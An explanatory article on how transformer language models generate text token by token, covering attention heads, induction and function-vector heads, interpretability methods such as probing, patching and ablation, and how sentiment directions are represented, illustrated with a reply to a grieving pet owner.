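# How transformer attention heads produce fluent emotional language, and whether a plan guides it

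## How a language model writes text one token at a time

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer, which stacks dozens of layers. Each layer contains many small units, called attention heads, that copy information from earlier words to later ones. No unit is designed to direct the others, yet the resulting text is coherent and often suits the emotional occasion. A person who types "My dog died this morning" will usually get condolences, then perhaps a question about the dog, in a consistently gentle tone.

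Some researchers hold that a model needs no plan to write such a reply, and others think they have found plans in the numbers it computes as it writes. Both groups are arguing about the same process, so it helps to follow the message about the dog through it step by step.

### From the message to a list of scores

The program first splits the message into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them complete words. Common words like "dog" and "morning" probably get one token each, while rarer words are split into several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Chat software also adds short markers that show where the user's turn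 ends and the assistant's begins, so the model receives a document that stops where the reply should start.

The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and holds one for every token position at every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Before the first layer, the hidden state for "died" is the same whatever text surrounds it. In each layer, the attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a second part, the MLP, transforms the hidden state at each position separately. By the upper layers, the hidden state for "died" can reflect that a dog died rather than, say, a phone battery.

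Each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but not on later ones, so the hidden state at "dog" contains nothing about "died". Only the last position has access to the whole message, and the program takes the next token from the prediction there. The model also computes a prediction at every earlier position, including one for what follows "My dog". These extra predictions confused philosophy graduate students at a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before they designed their tool. The program ignores them because the next word is already in the text, but it still uses the hidden states behind them because later positions draw on those states.

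At the last position, the model turns the final hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through one step with the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I", "Oh" and "That", and these were their logits for the first word of the reply to the bereaved owner. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probability of "I" rises to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.50 at a temperature of 2.

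Under softmax, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the other scores are. Many components can therefore each make a word slightly more or less likely, and their effects accumulate, so no single component has to determine the choice.

### The draw, and the next run

The program now draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "I", it appends "I" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The next three draws may give "'m", "so" and "sorry". A reply of eighty tokens takes eighty runs, and in the ordinary procedure no run revises an earlier token.

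Had the first draw fallen on "Oh", the second run would have had to continue from "Oh", and the reply might have opened with "Oh no" instead. The draw happens outside the network. When the model scores the first word, nothing in it can settle which of the likely candidates the draw will pick, and any preparation for later words has to survive that uncertainty. (At a very low temperature there is hardly any uncertainty left, because the top candidate nearly always wins.)

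The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. If "I", "'m", "so" and "sorry" have probabilities of 0.66, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the opening "I'm so sorry" has a probability of about 0.24. No separate step scores the opening as a unit. Some systems work this way only in part. *SDAR* (2025) treats running the model once per token as a bottleneck, and proposes combining this approach with diffusion, a method that can fill in several tokens together. The assistants most people know write one token at a time, and nearly all the research on planning concerns models that do.

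According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run of the model has only the fixed weights and the text so far. Working systems also store some intermediate numbers from earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache saves time but adds no information, because a fresh run could recompute those numbers from the weights and the text.

### Where the probabilities come from

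The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each part of the model computes. Training sets them in two main phases.

In pre-training, the model processes between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the token that actually comes next in the text is the correct answer. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, while 0.9 gives only about 0.11 and 0.01 gives about 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training procedure adds up these losses, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats the process with more text.

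The training text contains many messages about deaths, often followed by sympathy, so a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of "sorry" in such places. Nobody has to label the text as sad for this to happen. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, argues more generally that representing how a person in a document feels often helps a model predict what that person will write next. A frustrated customer, for example, phrases things differently from a satisfied one.

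After pre-training alone, a model continues documents of every sort. Given "My dog died this morning", it might continue the text as a diary entry or a short story. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a set character. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible replies, and training then makes the kind they preferred more probable. Sofroniew and colleagues liken the result to an author writing a character, with the model as the author and "the Assistant" as the character. The model still writes one token at a time, but post-training has changed its weights and therefore the probabilities of its next tokens, so it is now more likely to offer condolences than to continue a short story.

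Pre-training scores the model's prediction of each token separately, whereas human feedback applies to complete replies. A developer who rewards a kind reply rewards all its tokens together, including an opening word whose value depends on the words after it.

### Reading a model and changing it

A hidden state is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, and a researcher can learn very little by looking at it directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, have built tools to learn more from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools at length.

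A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from hidden states. To make a probe for sadness, the researcher collects hidden states from sad and cheerful messages and fits a formula that separates the two groups. In the simplest case, the formula defines a direction in the space of hidden states along which sadness varies. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained directions for emotions in a related way, by averaging hidden states over stories about each emotion. They then tested these directions on a message much like the one about the dog, in which the user's pet had "passed away this morning after fourteen years together". The hidden state at the last token before the reply was shifted towards "sad", so some information about sadness was present before the model wrote the first word.

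A probe's success can overstate what it shows about the model. Barez and colleagues point out that the information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany sadness, such as certain words. A sufficiently complex probe can even find a pattern in noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

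A feature is an interpretable unit, ideally standing for one concept, that an auxiliary network extracts from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs, including its hidden states). The auxiliary network learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers then name a direction, for example "loss of a pet", by looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilt states are imperfect, so a list of active features leaves out part of what the model computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions. When the rebuilt numbers replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

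Researchers use the remaining tools to change the model's internal numbers while it runs and watch the output. Steering adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$, giving $h + \alpha v$. If adding the sadness direction while the model answers a message about the weather makes the reply mournful, the direction can influence what the model writes. Barez and colleagues accept this as evidence of influence but don't call it an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several things at once and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

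Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher copies a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the same layer and position of the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state carried enough information to produce the change, but if it stays "Rome", the information that mattered was elsewhere. The same test would work with "My dog died this morning" and "My dog ate this morning". A researcher could copy hidden states from the first run into the second, layer by layer, and see which of them make the model offer condolences.

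Researchers ablate a model by switching off a component, or removing a direction from the hidden states, to see what the model can no longer do. A drop in performance shows that the model was relying on the missing part. It is harder to interpret a result with no drop, because models often store the same information in several places and another component may compensate.

A probe can show that a model's hidden state contains some information, but it takes an intervention to show whether the model uses it. Suppose a probe reads the hidden state where the model has just written "I'm" and correctly predicts that "sorry" will come two tokens later. The model may be choosing its words to lead to "sorry", or the hidden state may only contain the fact that the first message mentioned a death, which is enough to guess the word. To tell these apart, researchers have to alter the information and see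 whether the words before "sorry" change. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses transformers that process nested brackets to measure the gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. Probes read the nesting depth, and an ablation then removes the directions they found.

### What "nothing directs the text" can mean

Someone who claims that nothing directs a model's text may mean that no component controls the others. The basic design supports this claim because it gives no head control over the others. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result to a running sum that all later components can use. Training could still have produced a head on which many others depend, and ablation can test for this.

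The claim may instead be that the model has no representation of the coming text. This would mean that when the model scores "I" as the first word of its reply, its hidden states contain no information about "sorry" or the question that will end the reply.

The claim may also mean that no lasting state, such as a mood, runs through the reply. A person who hears about the dog stays moved from one word to the next, but a model runs again for every token, and the gentle tone of the fiftieth token could be computed anew from the message and the forty-nine tokens before it. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity, though they add that the model can track emotions by attending to earlier positions.

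Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the other two. A model with no controlling head could still plan ahead if many heads of equal influence jointly built up a representation of the word "sorry" three tokens early. A mood signal could stay active from the first token to the last and make each word choice gentler without containing any information about which words are coming. A single head could control all the others using only the text already written, with no lasting mood signal and no representation of the next sentence. A model could also represent the rhyme at the end of a line of verse in advance while working out the tone afresh at every token. Evidence that a model anticipates a word therefore doesn't show whether it has a lasting mood signal or a controlling head, and failing to find a lasting mood signal is not evidence against planning.

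There are three competing views on whether a language model plans what it writes. The first is that fluent text needs no plan, because predicting the next token well enough, over and over, produces coherent paragraphs. The second is that models plan internally, with hidden states that represent later words and influence the words leading up to them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) takes this approach and measures how much of the computation before a token concerns the tokens after it. The third is that signs of future text in hidden states are a by-product, because information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) named this the breadcrumbs hypothesis, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) has since defended it with measurements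 on Google's Gemma 2. All three views can be compatible with no single component directing the process. They differ on whether hidden states represent the coming text, and on whether the model uses that information before it writes those words.

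## What attention heads compute and how layers combine their results

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that carry information from one token position to another. So if a model prepares for the word "sorry" two tokens early, or keeps up a gentle tone for eighty tokens, the information involved must reach later positions through attention or through the text itself.

### How one head works

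At every position, an attention head multiplies the hidden state by three sets of weights to get three shorter lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Nobody assigns their meanings in advance, but roughly, the query stands for the kind of information that would help at this position, the key for the kind of information the position contains, and the value is the content the head can copy from it.

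Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a design for machine translation and put the calculation into one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one row per position. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, so a query and a key with similar patterns get a high score. Softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, converts each position's scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output at that position is the weighted average of the values.

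Each query or key has $d$ entries, 64 in the original model. If the entries were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a score would have variance $d$, so typical scores would be about $\sqrt{d}$, or 8, in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a range where training can hardly adjust the weights, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. For example, dividing scores of 16, 8 and 0 by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which spread the attention over three positions. Without the division, more than 99.9% of the attention would go to the first position.

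Models that write text need one more step, the causal mask, to keep each position from drawing on later ones. Before softmax, the model replaces the score of every later position with −∞, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

Suppose the text so far is "My dog died this morning. I feel so", and the model has to score the next word. In this example with invented numbers, one head at "so" gives "died" a score of 2, "dog" a score of 1 and "morning" a score of 0. These scores already include the division by $\sqrt{d}$, and all other tokens score too low to matter. A real value vector has dozens of entries, but this example follows only one direction, which stands for "sad".

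| Token | Score | Weight | Value along "sad" | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| died | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.00 |
| dog | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| morning | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |

The head's output along the "sad" direction is the total of the last column, about 2.24. Assume that each unit in this direction adds 1 to the logit of "sad" and doesn't change the logit of "happy", and that these are the only two candidates. If the logits were 1 for "sad" and 2 for "happy" before the head acted, "sad" had a probability of 27%. The head raises its logit to 3.24 and its probability to 78%.

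### Many heads and one running sum

A head computes one set of weights at each position, so it can take only one average there. A head that puts most of its weight on "died" can't also put most of it on "I feel", the words that make an adjective likely. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each layer eight heads with 64 numbers each instead of one head with 512, which takes about the same amount of computation. Current models have many more heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists 1,024 heads in 32 layers for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

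A further matrix expands each head's output to the full length of a hidden state, and the model adds the result to the hidden state at that position. The standard description joins the outputs of all heads in a layer into one long list before multiplying by a shared matrix, which makes the heads look like parts of a single machine. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and adding up the results. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently of one another. The running total is the residual stream, and at the end of the last layer it is simply a sum:

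$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_{\text{head}} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} o_{\text{MLP}}$$

The step that turns $x_{\text{final}}$ into logits is also additive, apart from a rescaling, so each head makes its own contribution to each logit.

The residual stream also works as a memory within one position. According to Elhage and colleagues, what a component writes there stays until another component removes it, so a sadness signal from layer 5 can still be available in layer 30. A head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so different heads can use different parts without interfering. The stream still gets crowded, because each MLP usually has about four times as many neurons (the numbers it computes internally) as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream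 outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by writing the negative of what is already there.

### Where a head reads from and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues also divided each head into two parts that can be studied separately. The query and key weights determine where the head reads from, while the value and output weights determine what it copies from there and how that changes the logits.

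Two changes to the example show the difference. If the owner had written "My dog slept this morning", with the same scores but a value of 0 at "slept", the head would still take most of its input from the verb, but it would add only 0.24 to "sad", raising that word's probability from 27% to 32%. If the sentence kept "died" with its original value, but the scores of "died" and "morning" were swapped, the head would add about 0.5 and the probability would be 38%, because the head would take little of its input from "died" even though the value there was unchanged.

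This division also limits what one head can express. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that made both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but these heads also had to do the same for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The words "in" and "at" determine how strongly the head reads from "keep", but the head then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, whether the current word is "in" or "at".

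### How two heads in different layers work together

A head in the first layer compares tokens using little more than their embeddings, while a head in a later layer works with hidden states that earlier heads have already changed. Those changes can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues called this composition. Their best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

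Suppose the owner had written "Mr Pickles died this morning" and the reply has got as far as "I'm so sorry about Mr". If "Mr" and "Pickles" are one token each, the model can find the next word as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Pickles" reads from the position just before it. It adds to the hidden state at "Pickles" the information that the preceding token was "Mr".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "Pickles" from this changed hidden state, so the key now reflects "Mr".
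3. At the second "Mr", at the end of the unfinished reply, the induction head's query matches keys that reflect "Mr". It therefore gives a high weight to the position of "Pickles".
4. The head copies the value from that position, which raises the logit of "Pickles".

Without the previous-token head, the other head's query for "Mr" would match the first "Mr", and it would copy "Mr" instead of the name that follows. The previous-token head alone can't reach back from the reply to the message. Together, the two heads can repeat a name that never appeared in training, because the procedure is the same for any pair of tokens.

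Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. They defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. These heads appeared early and rather suddenly in every model with more than one layer. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, perhaps by matching similar words as well as identical ones. They reported strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlational evidence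 for large models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later confirmed part of this by testing models on synthetic token sequences whose pattern they had to pick up from the prompt. Ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. But synthetic sequences suit induction heads unusually well, so writing a letter of condolence may not depend on these heads as much.

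Ordinary heads take this form as training adjusts their weights, without a developer designing them. How soon this happens depends on the training text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay it. Changing a model's design can also change how training divides the work among its parts. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads when copying a random sequence, while models with a built-in copying component had 4 and copied better.

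### Heads that represent a task

Most models complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", inferring the task from the examples. An induction head helps little here because "small" has not appeared in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to a set of heads whose outputs add up to a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to the hidden states can make the model produce opposites even without the examples. Some, but not all, of these heads behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

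Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task and a new case to solve. Removing either type of head lowered accuracy, though removing function-vector heads lowered it more. But many heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test and left in place the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

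Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, which is why their results seem to conflict with this one. They compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, which shows how much a longer context helps prediction in general. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three other models. The damage from removing function-vector heads leveled off after the first few tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A model probably uses both kinds of heads in a long conversation about a dead dog.

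A head's role can also change during training. In Pythia, a family of open research models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had shown strong induction behavior earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler stage from which the more abstract function-vector mechanism develops.

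### Heads that copy concepts

A good reply to the bereaved owner usually rephrases the message, perhaps mentioning the loss of a companion where the owner wrote that the dog died. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept induction heads, which could help with this because they copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which Llama 2 splits into three tokens, an ordinary induction head attends to the first token, while a concept induction head attends to the last, where the model has already combined the pieces into one meaning.

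Feucht and colleagues then switched off each group of heads in turn. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When asked to copy a whole sentence with 32 token-copying heads switched off, the model paraphrased it. It kept phrases such as "opalescent light" and "fiery orb", dropped an aside, and reordered the end of the sentence.

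They also used activation patching across languages. They gave Llama 2 one prompt to translate "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". So these heads carried the word's meaning but did not determine the language of the answer.

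Two follow-up papers support the distinction. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) combined the value and output weights of the concept heads into a single filter that extracts meaning from a hidden state. The same procedure with token-copying heads gives a filter that extracts the written form. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a small set of concept-copying heads made a model much less accurate when it had to keep using the right pronoun for a person, such as "he" for a technician.

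### What the MLPs add

An MLP takes the hidden state at one position, expands it, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks it again. In the original transformer,

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands 512 numbers to 2,048 and $W_2$ brings them back to 512. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. (Many newer models use a smoother function in its place.)

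The zeroing matters because sums alone can't express every combination of facts. If the attention weights are held fixed, the logits of a model without MLPs are a sum of separate contributions from its tokens, so "died" raises the logits of sad words by the same amount whether the subject is a dog or a phone battery. A neuron can respond to the combination. Suppose the hidden state at "died" has a 1 for "pet" and a 1 for "death", and a neuron computes $\max(0, \text{pet}+\text{death}-1.5)$. It outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Its output could add a "bereavement" signal that a phone battery would not trigger. Attention heads must first bring the information about "dog" to the position of "died", and a later head can carry the combined result to later positions.

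MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their limited success in understanding MLPs a major weakness of their work. The simple two-head account of induction comes from models without MLPs. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still retrieves earlier tokens by matching a repeated pattern. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested the MLP's role in copying in small open models by ablating the strongest induction head and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is far larger than a head, and removing it may disrupt many things at once, but the result makes it hard to argue that attention heads do the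 copying alone.

### The key-value cache as a memory

The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all earlier positions. When the model has written "I" and has to score the next token, each head computes a query at the new position, compares it with the stored keys and averages the stored values.

A reader can see from the text which token is at each position, but not the keys and values the model stores for it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 heads with 128 dimensions each, according to Yin and Steinhardt, so one key and one value per head come to 262,144 numbers per token.

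The random draw between tokens does not change these numbers. If the hidden state at the end of the owner's message contained a general sadness, or a representation of the word "sorry", heads at all later positions could read it there, whether the draw produced "I" or "Oh". So a plan or a mood could persist in the cache without appearing in the text. Attention makes this possible, but that doesn't establish whether models store plans or moods this way.

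Feucht and colleagues' experiments include a similar case over a very short distance. To find concept heads, they patched outputs at the position just before a copied word and measured the change in the probability of the word's second token, which the model predicts one position later. The visible tokens at that later position were the same with and without the patch, so the patched information must have reached it through attention.

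The number of layers limits how such a memory can develop. Attention in each layer reads hidden states as they enter that layer, so what the model computes in layer 20 at one position can reach layer 21 at a later position, but never layer 5 there. If the model revised a mood at each position, starting from the version at the previous position, each revision would use at least one layer, and a model with 32 layers could chain at most 32 revisions. A longer chain would have to go through the written words.

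Recurrent networks, the older design that transformers replaced, passed a single state from each word to the next. They could revise that state indefinitely, but information from a distant word had to survive every step in between. In a transformer, the fiftieth word of the reply can draw directly on "died". If a mood persists in the cache, it is probably more like a record that many later positions read than a single state that changes as the reply goes on.

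### What attention weights and ablations can hide

In a diagram of attention weights, a thick line from "so" to "died" may not explain why the model wrote "sad". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019 that cast doubt on such explanations. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes changed a lot. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this debate mostly concerned models that classify text, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed how much the early results refuted.

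Attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributes to a head's output, because the output also depends on the values. In the invented example, "morning" had a weight of only 0.09, but if its value had been 30, it would have added 2.7 to "sad", more than the 2.0 from "died". A large weight can also contribute little. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text when nothing matches their query, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists this among the reasons not to treat attention patterns as explanations. Elhage and colleagues found that the values at such tokens are small, so little information moves. They recommend multiplying each weight by the size of its value before interpreting the pattern. Even then, a picture of the induction head at "Mr" would show that it attends to "Pickles", but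 not that it depends on a different head two or ten layers below.

Ablation is a better test of what a head does, though other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer made another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of several sizes and families also partly compensate when a single head is ablated.

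In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model partly recovers from losing a main component because opposition from later components weakens, not because a backup switches on, as many people have thought. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict, and certain later components worked against that verdict in the intact model. Those components respond to the main signal, so removing it reduces their opposition and the verdict partly recovers.

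To test this, they varied the signal from the main neurons gradually. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal was intact, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it pointed the opposite way. A backup should stay flat and then jump at some point. Instead, the contribution of most components followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

in which $a$ is a constant and a negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted two doses held back for testing fairly well. I would not extend this to all self-repair, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsity and mostly studied a single task. It does explain how ablation can understate a head's importance without any reserve system in the model.

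Opposing heads can also hide each other's effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models a few examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one setting, removing the supporters lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 (in natural-log units), and removing the suppressors raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so that test alone would have missed both effects.

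### Whether a head can coordinate the others

A head can influence where later heads read from and what they copy, because those heads compute their queries, keys and values from the shared sum. The design gives no head control over the rest, but training can give some heads much more influence than others.

Elhage and colleagues found a simple case of interaction between layers in their two-layer model. Nearly all of it ran through one previous-token head in the first layer, and the induction heads in the second layer depended completely on that head's output. The head does not influence which name they copy, so "coordination" would overstate the relationship.

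Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English translation prompt into a German-to-Russian one. Llama 2 still translated the German word, but into English. The heads had set the kind of answer, while other components supplied its content. In a related experiment, Yin and Steinhardt scrambled the answers in the example prompts and added the function vector about a third of the way through each model's layers. Most models recovered most of their accuracy. A head that carried an emotional tone or the rhyme at the end of a line could shape a reply in much the same way.

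Even this kind of influence depends on the task. Wang found a group of heads that suppressed correct answers on the rule task but supported them on an antonym task. A head may therefore coordinate others in one kind of text and do something different in another.

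## How emotional tone is represented and which heads carry it

In the invented example "My dog died this morning. I feel so", one attention head copied a value along a "sad" direction from "died" to the end of the sentence. Since 2017, researchers have looked for similar directions and heads in real models. They first studied the difference between good and bad reviews, then individual emotions such as anger and fear.

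### From a sentiment unit to a sentiment direction

An early result came from a recurrent network, not a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were positive. Yet one of its 4,096 internal units tracked sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the text was. On movie reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave the right label 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

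The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at 1, the network produced positive reviews of products such as hammocks and trousers, and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products. The control was imperfect, since one of the "negative" reviews begins with "Great little item."

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in transformers, using GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They found a direction in the hidden states rather than a single unit. Their material was a template, "I thought this movie was ___, I ___ed it", which they filled with either positive or negative words. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average hidden state at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones:

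$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n$$

All five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2's first layer, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored at most 0.02).

In GPT-2's later layers, the sentiment direction represents what a phrase means in context, which can be the opposite of what its words usually suggest. Tigges and colleagues tested this with negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side of the direction but move to the positive side within a few layers. Across 27 examples of this kind, the value changed sides in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

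Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction, by patching only the part of the hidden state that lies along it. In Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping this part between a positive and a negative template review reversed every prediction when they used the direction found by the most effective of five methods. On phrases from real movie reviews, that direction reversed 53.5% of predictions, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four methods and less than 1% for a random direction. The most effective method searches for the direction with the largest influence on the output, and they warn that such a search can push hidden states to values that don't normally occur. The direction clearly matters, but its measured importance on natural text depends a lot on the method used to find it.

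### Sentiment stored at punctuation

Tigges and colleagues found late heads that, at the end of a review, attend directly back to a word such as "hated", but they also found an indirect route. They traced the template task in the smallest GPT-2 to nine heads. The prompt ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and some of the nine heads first write sentiment to the word "movie", where others then read it. "Movie" is neither positive nor negative, so it serves here as a place to store a summary.

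The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model relied on this more heavily. In one test, it read a short story in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ended with "John feels very", and the model had to choose between words like "nervous" and "excited". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To test whether that comma carried the sentiment, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention patterns and swapped the stored values between loving and hating versions of the story. Swapping them at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, swapping them only at the commas reduced it by 37%, and swapping them in both places reduced it by 75%.

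The summaries at the full stops mattered more as the text grew longer. With no extra text after "John loves parties.", the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant detail added, such as the color of John's hat, they had 1.15 times the effect.

The same thing happened in real movie reviews that contained commas. On reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half of the full loss, even though the reviews weren't chosen for where their commas fell.

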